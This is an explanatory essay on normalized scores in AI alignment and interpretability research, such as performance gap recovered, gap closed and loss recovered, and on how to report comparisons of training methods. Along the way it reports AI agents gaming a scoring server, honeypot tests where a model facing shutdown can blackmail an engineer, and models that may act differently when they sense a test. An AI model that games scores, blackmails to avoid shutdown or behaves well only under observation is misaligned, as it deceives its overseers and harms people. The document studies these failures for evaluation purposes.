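Companies train chatbots partly on people's judgments of their answers. This may stop working once AI systems produce things that people can't evaluate, such as a million lines of complicated code. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied the problem with a small language model in the role of the human supervisor and a large one in the role of the more capable system. For each task, they took three steps:

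1. Train the small model on correct labels. Its accuracy afterwards is the lower reference.
2. Have the small model label new examples, and train the large model on those labels, mistakes included. This large model is the "student".
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the upper reference, or "ceiling".

The *performance gap recovered* (PGR) is the share of the gap between the two references that the student closes. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), which follows the same procedure, gives this formula:

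**PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)**

A performance gap recovered (PGR) score of 0 means the student is only as accurate as its supervisor, and a score of 1 means it lost no accuracy by learning from the supervisor's flawed labels.

Burns and colleagues tested models from the GPT-4 family on 22 language datasets, on chess puzzles, and on predicting which of two chatbot answers people preferred. The largest students often had a PGR above 50% on the language tasks, but PGR on the preference task was usually about 10%. They then changed the training to make the student more confident in its own answers, even where these contradicted the supervisor. For the largest student and the smallest supervisor, this raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

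### How the references move the PGR

Suppose the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 67% and the ceiling model 70%. The student has closed 7 points of a 10-point gap, for a PGR of 0.70. The table shows what happens when one or more of these numbers change:

| Weak supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 67% | 70% | 0.70 |
| 60% | 67% | 74% | 0.50 |
| 64% | 67% | 70% | 0.50 |
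| 68% | 69% | 70% | 0.50 |
| 68% | 70% | 70% | 1.00 |

If better tuning raises the ceiling model's accuracy to 74%, the PGR falls to 0.50, although the student is the same. When the gap between the weak model and the ceiling model is only 2 points, an error of 1 point in the student's accuracy moves the PGR by 0.5. Errors of that size are common, because an accuracy near 70% on a test of 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 1.4 points. Some of the error cancels if all three models answer the same questions.

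The ceiling is in practice the result of one training recipe, although Burns and colleagues describe it as "everything the strong model knows". A new method may improve that recipe too. On the preference task, they first trained the large model to predict the text of chatbot conversations, without showing it which answers people preferred. This step helped both the student and models trained on correct labels, so the researchers added it to the ceiling model's training. The PGR still rose by about 10 to 20 percentage points.

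That correction can change a conclusion. If an extra step raises the student from 67% to 69% and the ceiling from 70% to 73%, the PGR is 0.90 with the old ceiling and 0.69 with the new one. The step has only made the large model better at the task, but with the old ceiling it seems to help the student overcome its supervisor's mistakes.

PGR also depends on which checkpoint is scored. Large students often improved early in training and then got worse as they learned to copy the supervisor's errors. On the language tasks, using the correct labels to choose the best checkpoint gave a PGR 15 percentage points higher than training to the end, and 10 points higher than using the weak labels to choose it. Burns and colleagues call using the correct labels this way cheating, because a real supervisor would not have those labels. Tuning an offline agent in the simulator gives the same kind of unfair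 help.

The lower reference has a different weakness because it measures the supervisor rather than the large model before training. On chess puzzles, some students with very weak supervisors did worse than the same large model without puzzle training. For example, if the supervisor solves 20% of the puzzles and the ceiling model solves 80%, a student that solves 40% has a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.33, even if training on the weak labels made the large model worse by lowering its score from 45% to 40%.

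A PGR also depends on which two models the researchers pair. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) tested this on an image-recognition task with supervisors trained for different lengths of time. The PGR fell steadily as the supervisor's accuracy dropped further below the ceiling of 0.74. Burns and colleagues found that larger students had a higher PGR on the language tasks but a lower one on chess. PGRs from papers that use different pairs of models therefore can't show which method is better.

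### The agents that reached 0.97

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gave this research problem to nine AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat (about half a billion parameters) and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base (about four billion). The main task was again to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. Each agent proposed methods, ran experiments and shared findings with the others. It could submit predictions to a server as often as it liked and receive a PGR each time.

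Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, after a total of 800 hours of work that cost about $18,000.

The PGR of 0.97 is probably too high as an estimate of how well the method works on new data. Wen and colleagues did not give the agents the correct labels, but the agents chose their methods by the same PGR that the researchers report. The researchers acknowledge that letting agents score their methods without limit turned the test set into a validation set. In an extreme case, an agent tried many random seeds, kept the best model and used it to train the next generation. Some agents also found ways to score well without solving the intended problem, and the researchers disqualified those entries.

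One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.93, combined the predictions of 16 training runs. Combining models usually improves accuracy whatever labels they were trained on, so a fair ceiling for this method would combine 16 models trained on correct labels.

Tests on other tasks are better evidence. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the study, reports that the researchers applied two of the best methods to checking mathematical answers and computer code, allowing changes only to the hyperparameters. The top method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, the latter about twice what the human-tuned methods achieved. The other had a PGR of 0.75 on mathematics but made performance worse on code, where it relied on the large model's own poor first guesses.

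Wen and colleagues also tried one method, which had reached a PGR of 0.78 in the original experiment, on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, using Anthropic's production training system. It improved the score on a test of helpfulness preferences by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They suspect that their way of asking the model which answer it preferred was too simple. The agents found methods that work for this pair of small models, and at least one that carries over to other tasks, but the production trial gives no evidence that they help with a large model.

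### The share of a safety gap closed

A later Anthropic project set the lower reference at the model's own score before alignment training, which avoids the problem with the chess students. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models. These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Three to five benchmarks measured each behaviour, with 1 as a perfect score:

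**gap closed = (score after training − score before training) / (1 − score before training)**

One of the benchmarks checks whether a model's answers stick to a source document. The original model scored 0.577 on it, so a method that raises the score to about 0.79 closes half the gap.

The starting score determines how much each improvement counts. A gain of 0.05 closes half the gap for a model that starts at 0.90, but only about 5% of it for one that starts at 0.05. Chen and colleagues used a model for a given behaviour only if it started between 0.05 and 0.90 on every benchmark. A higher score would leave too little room for improvement, and a score near zero might mean that the model lacks an ability the test requires, which alignment training would not be expected to supply. They also required at least 25 independently graded examples in each benchmark.

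The overall score is the geometric mean of the gaps closed on each benchmark, so a method has to improve on all of them. Closing 80%, 80% and 1% of three gaps gives an arithmetic mean of 54% but a geometric mean of only 19%. A method scores zero if it fails to improve on even one benchmark or if the model's general abilities clearly suffer. It can therefore score zero even if it greatly reduced the bad behaviour on most of the tests.

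The share of the gap that the best methods closed ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for exploiting flaws in a reward. The benchmarks and target models differed between behaviours, so these figures don't show that sycophancy is harder to fix in general.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety. On deception, they report that the agents closed 85% of the gap on average over several runs, while six human proposals averaged 20%. The people had up to eight hours each and could not revise their ideas after seeing a score. The agents' result in each run was the best of roughly 150 attempts, which the researchers say biases it upwards. The comparison is between a long automated search and single human attempts, and they present it as a reason to let people refine what the agents find.

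The improvements themselves have better support. For all ten behaviours, the method with the highest score also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods usually reduced the bad behaviour in Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents situations to provoke misconduct in another. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

In a final experiment, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Training on the agent's data closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score, while Anthropic's full alignment training, used for the released Opus 4.8, closed 72%. It would be equally correct to report the agent's result as about 90% (65/72), using the released model as the upper reference instead of a perfect score.

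### Loss recovered

A two-point scale is also common in interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. A language model processes text as long lists of numbers called activations. A *sparse autoencoder* represents these activations as a combination of a few features, chosen from thousands or millions, and then reconstructs the original numbers from them. Researchers hope people can understand individual features, such as one that is active when the text is about a particular topic.

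To check how much information the autoencoder loses, researchers put its reconstruction in place of the original activations and let the model continue. They then measure the model's *loss*, which is lower when it predicts the next word better. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, turns this into a score that is equivalent to:

**loss recovered = (loss with deletion − loss with autoencoder) / (loss with deletion − original loss)**

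"Deletion" means replacing the activations with zeros. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) explains that an autoencoder that always outputs zeros scores 0%, and one that reconstructs its input perfectly scores 100%.

Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k*, a web page about an autoencoder for one of Google's small Gemma models, reports an original loss of 2.94, a loss of 3.05 with the autoencoder and a loss of 12.44 with deletion. The score is (12.44 − 3.05) / (12.44 − 2.94), or about 0.99.

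Deleting the activations, which sets the lower reference, leaves the model about as bad as random guessing. Gemma predicts each token (a word or part of a word) from a vocabulary of about 256,000, and assigning every token the same probability would give a loss of 12.45. Because the reference range is so wide, even a seriously damaged model can get a high score. A model with a loss of 3.89 would still score 0.90, although it would be as uncertain as if it were choosing among 49 equally likely tokens at each step, compared with 19 for the original model.

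Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) make this objection in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* and offer another scale. They trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4, and it scored 98.2% on the deletion scale. On their scale, it scored 10%, because training a language model to match the loss of GPT-4 with the autoencoder inserted would take 10% of the computing power used to train GPT-4.

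Both figures describe the same autoencoder. The 98.2% is high because deletion does so much damage, and the 10% is low partly because large increases in computing power reduce loss only slightly. The 10% is more informative for someone who wants to explain GPT-4's behaviour, since it shows that the autoencoder loses much of what distinguishes GPT-4 from weaker models. It is harder to calculate because one must know how loss depends on computing power for similar models.

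Researchers still use the deletion scale. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) defines it for the loss and also for a related measure, the KL divergence, which compares the model's full set of predicted probabilities with and without the autoencoder:

**KL score = 1 − (divergence with autoencoder / divergence with deletion)**

For the Gemma autoencoder, the two divergences are 0.10 and 10.06, so this score is also 0.99.

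A more demanding baseline is an autoencoder that has learned very little. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained autoencoders with part of the network frozen at random values. These did only modestly worse on the loss and the KL divergence than fully trained autoencoders. A version whose feature directions could change only slightly from their random starting points came close to full training and sometimes beat it. A high score is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found meaningful features.

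The upper reference has a similar problem. Gao and colleagues point out that an autoencoder with unlimited features could reconstruct activations perfectly by assigning a separate feature to every possible list of them, but it would explain nothing. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) found that autoencoders trained directly to preserve the model's predictions matched others on loss but did notably worse on several SAEBench tests of how useful their features were. *SAEBench* treats the balance between accurate reconstruction and few active features as "necessary but not sufficient" for a good autoencoder.

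### Harm compared with a random agent

Some alignment benchmarks measure harm, so a lower score is better. In MACHIAVELLI, which Alexander Pan and colleagues introduced in 2023, an agent plays text adventures by choosing among listed actions. Annotations record what each choice does to other characters. The benchmark compares the harm with that done by an agent that chooses at random:

**relative harm = 100 × (agent's harm / random agent's harm)**

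A score of 0 means no harm, and 100 means as much harm as the random agent does. An agent that scores 80 therefore does 20% less harm than the random agent, which may still be a lot of harm in a game with many opportunities to lie and kill.

According to *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025), the benchmark measures disutility as the number of scenes in which the agent's action reduced other characters' well-being. It also counts ethical violations of 13 kinds, such as deception, stealing and spying. A count doesn't measure how much harm the agent does in a scene, and an agent whose story ends early has fewer chances to do harm.

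The random agent's behaviour also determines how much each act changes the score. If it kills twice per game and deceives 40 times, one extra killing adds 50 points to the killing score, while one extra deception adds 2.5 points to the deception score. Percentages for rare violations are therefore unstable. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* reports only the ten most frequent kinds of violation, and uses 10 of the 30 test games because training an agent for each game takes several hours.

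Chen and colleagues also use MACHIAVELLI, but measure how far training moves a model from its original score towards a perfect one. A model that started out more harmful than a random agent could move much of the way to a perfect score and still end up close to 100 on the random-agent scale.

### Unconstrained agents and cost limits

In *safe reinforcement learning*, an agent collects rewards and incurs costs, for example when a simulated robot hits an obstacle. The aim is to earn as much reward as possible while keeping the average cost per episode below a limit.

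Alex Ray, Joshua Achiam and Dario Amodei introduced Safety Gym, a suite of such tasks, in 2019. They compare each agent with one trained by PPO to maximize reward and ignore costs:

**relative return = agent's return / unconstrained agent's return**

**relative violation = (agent's cost − limit) / (unconstrained agent's cost − limit)**

An agent that stays within the limit has a violation of zero. Suppose the cost limit is 25, the unconstrained agent has a return of 20 and a cost of 60, and the safe agent has a return of 12 and a cost of 32. The safe agent keeps 60% of the unconstrained agent's return, and its relative violation is (32 − 25)/(60 − 25), or 0.20.

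The unconstrained agent is a useful comparison because it shows how much reward is lost by adding safety constraints. But its behaviour depends on its training settings. If longer training raised its cost to 95, the safe agent's relative violation would fall to 0.10, even though the safe agent hit things just as often as before.

Dividing the cost by the limit avoids this dependence. With a limit of 25, the safe agent's cost of 32 becomes 1.28, and any value above 1 is a failure. The result still depends on the limit, and the same agent would pass at 0.80 if the limit were 40. But the limit is an openly chosen requirement, and it does not change when another research group trains a better agent.

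### Win rates against a reference model

Chatbot developers often report how frequently people, or another AI model acting as judge, prefer their model's answers to those of a fixed reference model:

**win rate = (wins + half of ties) / number of comparisons**

This scale has only one reference model, which would score 50% against itself. The endpoints of 0% and 100% are the limits of the measure, and there is no second model to show how good an answer could be.

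As models improve, a fixed reference becomes too easy to beat. AlpacaEval, a widely used automatic test, compared models' answers with those of OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and later switched to a version of GPT-4. Win rates from before and after the switch are not comparable.

An old reference also makes large differences look small. Suppose model A beats the reference 90% of the time and model B beats it 95% of the time, which are odds of 9 to 1 and 19 to 1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of analysing paired comparisons, B's odds against A are then 19 to 9, so B should beat A about 68% of the time. That is 18 points above an even split, although the two models' win rates against the old reference differ by only 5 points.

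That calculation assumes that a single number describes each model's strength, but real preferences can be less consistent. Model B may beat the reference more often than model A does because its answers are longer or more polite, yet still lose when judges compare it directly with A. A direct comparison is therefore a better way to find out which of two models people prefer than two win rates against a third.

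### When is such a scale the right choice?

A two-point scale works best when both reference points matter to the question. Performance gap recovered (PGR) is a good measure of how much a model loses by learning from a weak supervisor, because the supervisor's accuracy and the model's accuracy when trained on perfect labels are the natural limits. The gap between them has to be much larger than the errors in the scores, and the supervisor and both versions of the model need equally careful training.

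Loss recovered and raw loss rank sparse autoencoders on the same layer of the same model in the same order, so loss recovered adds nothing to that comparison. A common scale becomes useful when researchers average over several layers or models, but the reference ranges then act as weights, as they do in Atari. A win rate makes most sense when the reference is the model a company would otherwise keep using, because the company has to choose between that model and the new one.

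Relative scales are a poor way to decide whether a system is safe enough to use. If a model complies with half of all harmful requests and training closes 90% of the gap to perfect refusal, the model still complies with one in 20. That rate may be tolerable for requests for rude jokes, but not for requests for instructions on making a weapon.

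## Which reporting lessons hold for comparisons of alignment methods?

Most of the lessons from games and simulated robots also hold for alignment methods. Reported gains have shrunk or disappeared when other researchers tuned the baseline properly or repeated the tests, though a few differences have survived. But alignment has no equivalent of a game score for deciding which of two models did better, which limits what better reporting can achieve.

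### Eight ways to learn from preferences

Developers often train a chatbot in two stages after it has learned to predict text. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learns to imitate example answers. In *preference training*, it learns from pairs of answers to the same question, one of which a person or another model has marked as better. The standard method for the second stage is direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. A setting called β controls the balance between fitting these preferences and staying close to the model from the first stage.

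Researchers have proposed dozens of alternatives to DPO, usually with evidence that the new method works better. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, compared DPO with seven of these alternatives on the same models and data. They tried at least six values of β and four learning rates for every method. Two of the methods, ORPO and ASFT, originally combined the two training stages and had no β, so the researchers added a separate first stage and a β to each.

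GPT-4o preferred the tuned models' summaries of Reddit posts to reference summaries between 87.2% and 92.6% of the time, so the choice of method changed the win rate by at most 5.4 points. Tuning β changed ASFT's win rate by 43.4 points. With β left at 1, which gives the original formula, ASFT would have won less than half the time, and researchers might have dismissed it.

The methods were also hard to tell apart on a broader set of instructions when the model had three billion parameters. With eight billion, *pairwise* methods did better than *pointwise* ones. Pairwise methods, such as DPO and ORPO, train on the gap between the scores of the two answers. Pointwise methods, such as ASFT, raise the better answer's score and lower the worse one's separately. On Arena-Hard, where a language model judges the answers, the four pairwise methods scored between 19.0% and 21.5% and the four pointwise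 methods between 13.5% and 17.3%. Of the 70 ways to divide eight methods into two groups of four, this one gives the largest gap, so the p-value is 1/70, or 0.014. The pattern was the same for Mistral 7B, a model from another company.

Other comparisons have found differences between broader kinds of training. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained small Qwen models on grade-school mathematics problems. At 1.5 billion parameters, an online reinforcement learning method reached 58.0%, against 49.1% for DPO. Each figure averages three runs, with a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, so chance can't explain the gap. But five methods that were 19.3 points apart on the grade-school problems finished within 0.54 points of each other on a harder mathematics test. And SimPO, the worst preference method at 1.5 billion parameters, was the best of those Li tested at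 seven billion.

### The 30-question test

Much recent work uses reinforcement learning to improve a language model's reasoning, with a program checking whether each answer is correct. The aim is ability rather than good behaviour, but as in alignment, researchers test a model before and after training and credit the method with the difference.

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed used to generate the answers. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 questions, scores for the same model varied by up to 15 points, with each question worth 3.3 points. Changing the temperature, a setting for how randomly the model picks its words, also changed scores by up to 15 points, and running the same test on different computers changed them by up to 8.

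The researchers then retested published models under standard conditions, testing each model ten times on each AIME competition. The table shows some of the models trained from R1-Distill, a small reasoning model released by DeepSeek. The figures after ± are standard deviations across tests.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill, before further training | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 |
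| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 ± 4.6 | 24.7 ± 6.5 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 |

In the retest, the Open-RS models showed no significant improvement, despite reported gains of 10 to 15% on several tests. The retest did confirm DeepScaleR's gain and the gains from supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions. OpenThinker, for example, scored 30.5% on AIME 2024, compared with 12.3% for the model it started from.

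### Starting scores that were too low

A gain can also look large because the starting model's score is too low. In a 2025 essay, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning for language models. Most of them reported a score for the starting model well below the figure in its official release or in standardized tests. Some trained models scored lower than their starting models did when tested correctly.

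One of the seven is by Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random, and its score on the MATH-500 test still rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. According to Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards*, a summary of the paper, the starting score was 49.4%. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3% for the same model. If we keep the trained models' scores and replace only the starting score, the result changes as follows:

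| Starting score | Gain from random rewards | Gain from correct rewards | Random gain as a share of correct gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49.4% | 21.4 points | 29.1 points | 74% |
| 64.3% | 6.5 points | 14.2 points | 46% |

The second row may be unfair to the paper, since better test conditions might have raised the trained models' scores too. But other evidence also suggests that the starting model was capable of more. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, by the Spurious Rewards team, reports that an irrelevant prompt raised the model's MATH-500 score by 19.4% (presumably percentage points) over the default prompt. That is nearly as much as training with random rewards raised it.

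The essay doesn't show that reinforcement learning is useless. Three other models trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 12 to 15 points above its 64.3% when Hochlehnert and colleagues retested them.

### Publish the scores and the outputs

Papers that report a score relative to two references, such as performance gap recovered, should also print the method's raw score and both reference scores. Readers can compare a starting score of 49.4% with other people's results, but they can't check "a gain of 21 points" or a share of a gap closed that way.

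Chandak and colleagues also ask researchers to release the trained models and every answer behind the reported scores. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, shows that such answers can reveal when a model lost credit only because of its formatting. Some programs that grade multiple-choice tests look only for a letter inside a box, a convention from mathematics papers. They give no credit to a model that ends with "The correct answer is B", even when B is correct.

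Lyu generated answers from models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, then graded them with two programs. The first read only answers in boxes, and the second also read answers in the text. On 500 science questions, the gain for one pair of models was 30.6 points with the first program and 9.8 with the second. Across four pairs of models with seven billion parameters and three tests outside mathematics, the average gain was 22.5 points with the first program and 4.0 with the second, so about 82% of the apparent improvement came from the format of the answers.

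In another pair of models, with 32 billion parameters and a different training recipe, almost none of the gain came from formatting, so readers can't correct published results by a standard amount. But anyone with the saved answers can regrade them without retraining a model. A test of refusals could have the same fault if it looked for a phrase such as "I can't help with that".

### Give the baseline the same tuning

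*The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues, 2026) measured how much DPO depends on its learning rate and β. It rated the resulting chatbots with Elo scores, the system used in chess. For a model with four billion parameters, the best settings scored 295 points above the worst, which means the better chatbot should win about 84.5% of comparisons. The best settings scored only 176 points above the model before preference training, a win rate of 73.3%, and the worst scored below it. A new method could therefore beat badly tuned DPO by more points than well-tuned DPO gains over the original model.

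Each combination of settings had only one training run, so chance may account for part of the 295 points. Still, copying settings from another paper is risky. For both of the largest models, the best settings for one preference dataset were the worst of the nine combinations compared on another.

When tuning DPO for each comparison, researchers could stop the least promising runs after about 30% of training, as long as they did the same for the new method. By that point, the ranking of the settings had a correlation of 0.63 to 0.90 with the final ranking, depending on the size of the model.

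Tuning a baseline as thoroughly as the new method won't help if the baseline's code is faulty. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) examined five methods that combine supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in one stage. Bugs in widely used software had lowered the baselines' scores in the published comparisons. With the bugs fixed, supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning beat all five methods on problems like those in training. It is therefore worth checking a baseline's scores against those from other groups before tuning anything.

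### Repeat the training as well as the test

Testing one model 20 times shows how good that model is, but not whether the method would produce an equally good model again. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned models five times on the same data and settings, changing only the seed. In the most extreme case, the harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. All the fine-tuned models were more harmful than the originals, so one run would have been enough to show that fine-tuning reduced safety, but not to rank two datasets whose scores differed by a few hundredths.

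Results also vary between training runs of larger models. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports a 7.7-point range in accuracy across three training runs of a 35-billion-parameter model, which is larger than the effect of any change the researchers tried to the data or training recipe. But the model always reasoned in Greek, as intended, in all three runs. The variation depends on what researchers measure, so they need to estimate it separately for each result.

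When retraining is too expensive, a paper can at least make clear what was repeated. Retraining every model was too expensive for *SHARD* (2026), which presents a method for making models safe without making them unhelpful. The paper instead reports how much the results changed when the same trained models answered each question five times, and warns that this is no substitute for new training runs.

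*DACE* (2026), which trains a model against an automated attacker, gives a fuller account. Its developers ran their method and its main rival three times each on one of their three models. The main differences in safety were 10 to 100 times as large as the variation between runs. The developers describe any difference between the two methods in following instructions or answering harmless requests as noise. This is more useful than a table in which the new method scores highest on every measure, because it shows which differences are larger than the variation between runs.

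Researchers also need to check that their repeated runs differ. Li's DPO runs at 1.5 billion parameters scored exactly 51.18% with three different seeds, which would have made the method look perfectly reliable. The scores were identical because the software that shuffled the training data ignored the seed. After Li fixed this, the average was 49.1%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points.

### Explain what the interval covers

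The uncertainty in a language model's score can come from the choice of questions, the randomness in the answers or the training run. A confidence interval that accounts for only one of these sources may be much too narrow for a claim that involves the others. For example, testing a model ten times on the same 30 competition questions gives a good estimate of its score on those questions, but little information about its score on next year's. The bootstrap intervals described earlier can account for several sources if researchers resample both training runs and questions.

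Intervals also keep readers from treating a lack of evidence as evidence of no difference. Li trained DPO and 19 variants five times each and reports that none was significantly better than DPO. The leading variant was 4.1 points ahead, with a p-value of 0.013. That would pass the usual threshold of 0.05, but Li used 0.0026 because there were 19 comparisons. The stricter threshold is sensible because, even if none of the variants differed from DPO, there would be a 62% chance that at least one of 19 independent comparisons would pass 0.05.

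But the experiment was likely to miss moderate improvements. DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so with five runs only gains of more than about 5 points could be reliably detected at the stricter threshold. In the runs after the seed problem was fixed, a variant called IPO beat DPO by 3.2 points, several times the variation between runs. So the results don't justify Li's advice that people can safely ignore all the variants, although they do rule out most of them being large improvements.

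### Choose the tests before seeing the results

The choice of tests can decide which method wins, as in Omi and colleagues' comparison of offline methods. In Mahadik and colleagues' experiments with the four-billion-parameter model, the best learning rate for knowledge and reasoning tests was five times the best rate for chat tests. A researcher who has seen both sets of results can emphasize whichever favours the new method.

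The remedy is to write down the tests, the main measure and any rules for excluding data before training begins. Lyu, for example, finalized the list of questions before generating any answers. If the results later prompt researchers to add a test, they can report it separately as exploratory.

A fixed test loses its value if its questions enter the training data or if developers keep adjusting their methods to improve on it. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) recommends checking whether the training data contains test questions and, if it does, treating the test as a measure of memory. New questions also help, so Hochlehnert and colleagues included the 2025 competition. Researchers who choose their tests in advance therefore need to commit to a set of new questions as well as the familiar ones.

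### Test for more than the training targeted

One of the clearest examples of a score that improved without a matching improvement elsewhere comes from Anthropic. Its researchers had built *honeypots*, fictional situations that give a model a goal and an unethical way to achieve it. For example, a model might learn that a company plans to shut it down, and find evidence of an affair that it could use to blackmail the engineer responsible. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of training Claude Sonnet 4 to behave better in three of these tests.

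The first approach was to train directly on similar situations. About 10,000 examples in which the assistant did not take the bait reduced the rate of misconduct from 22% to only 15%. Examples that better explained why the assistant acted as it did reduced the rate to about 3%, which is 86% of the way to a perfect score on the "gap closed" scale from the previous section. But the direct training did not reduce misconduct in separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations.

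The researchers then tried conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. These are much less like the test, since the assistant has no decision of its own to make. Three million tokens of these conversations improved the honeypot score as much as about 85 million tokens of honeypot examples, and the resulting model also did best overall on the audit. A comparison based only on the honeypots would have missed the audit result, which is the more important advantage of the advice data.

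Anthropic's released models fit this pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on artificial honeypots and almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on the honeypots. The two models differ in many other ways, so the controlled experiments on Sonnet 4 are better evidence.

Kutasov and colleagues point out that training on a test can be worse than ineffective, because it removes the visible symptom and makes the remaining problem harder to detect. An audit should therefore be as different as possible from both the training data and the main test. Researchers should not use it to choose between versions of their method, and if they do, they need another audit.

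### Where the comparison with games breaks down

Everyone agrees on how many points an agent got in Breakout, even if the score may be a poor measure of intelligence. There is no such agreement about how honest or harmless a chatbot is, so researchers use many partial tests, which can conflict. Mahadik and colleagues found that their chat tests mostly ranked DPO settings in similar orders, while their tests of particular abilities barely agreed with each other. Agreement between tests is reassuring, but they may all reward the same irrelevant quality, such as length.

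The judge is often a language model. Mahadik and colleagues had two models judge the same answers. For chatbots with 1.7 billion parameters or more, the judges' rankings of the settings had correlations of 0.90 to 0.98. For the smallest chatbot the correlation was −0.27, perhaps because its answers were too similar to tell apart. Even high agreement can't rule out a bias that both judges share. Kutasov and colleagues had a related problem when they used Anthropic's own preference model to select training examples. It worked worse than giving another model a simple instruction for selecting them, and the researchers believe that the preference model, like Claude, had a poor idea of how to behave in those situations. People therefore need to check a sample of the judgments, especially where judges disagree.

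Averages are also riskier in safety tests than in games. If a model behaves perfectly in 15 of 20 test areas and fails completely in the other five, its interquartile mean is still 100%, because it ignores the lowest quarter of scores. Ignoring those scores protects an Atari comparison from a few unusual games, but in a safety test they may be the ones that matter. Researchers should report severe failures as counts, along with the number of attempts. Even if a model has no failures in 1,000 independent attempts, its true failure rate could be as high as about 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million similar uses.

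An Atari agent's whole task is the game, so it can't behave well for an examiner and differently in real use. A language model might, because it may have read about the test during training or may respond to signs that a situation is artificial. Kutasov and colleagues reduced the first problem by using models trained before Anthropic published its honeypots. But Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, and the researchers think the model was partly continuing a dramatic story. More training runs or narrower confidence intervals would not show how the same model behaves in real use.

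The computing time needed to repeat a training run varies enormously. Li's 240 or so runs took about 235 hours on H100 graphics processors and cost roughly $700, so there is little excuse for single runs with small models. Mahadik and colleagues used about 8,454 GPU-hours for training, and running everything five times would have taken more than 42,000. Companies can't train their largest models five times to compare two methods. Repeating the comparison on small models is feasible but may give the wrong answer, as the reversal in SimPO's ranking shows. A reasonable compromise is to repeat the baseline at full size at least once, as *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* recommends, and treat differences no larger than the gap between those runs as unproven.

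### One comparison, reported twice

Suppose researchers compare a new safety-training method, X, with DPO, starting from a model that complies with 20% of harmful requests. In a bad report, they use DPO's default settings, which reduces compliance to 12%, and the best of five runs of X, which reduces it to 6%. They publish only the share of the gap that each method closes.

The numbers in this example are invented. In the good report, researchers try 24 settings for each method, then train each method five times with its best settings and report the averages. They also include an audit they chose in advance and count severe failures in 10,000 further attempts per run.

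| | Starting model | DPO | Method X | X minus DPO (95% interval across training runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bad report** | | | | |
| Safety gap closed | – | 40% | 70% | – |
| **Good report** | | | | |
| Harmful requests answered | 20.0% | 8.0% | 7.0% | −1.0 points (−2.6 to 0.6) |
| Share of gap to 0% closed | 0% | 60% | 65% | 5 points (−3 to 13) |
| Misconduct in separate audit | 9.0% | 5.2% | 6.1% | 0.9 points (−0.8 to 2.6) |
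| Severe failures per run of 10,000 attempts | 41 | 0 to 2 | 2 to 6 | Too few runs for a reliable interval |
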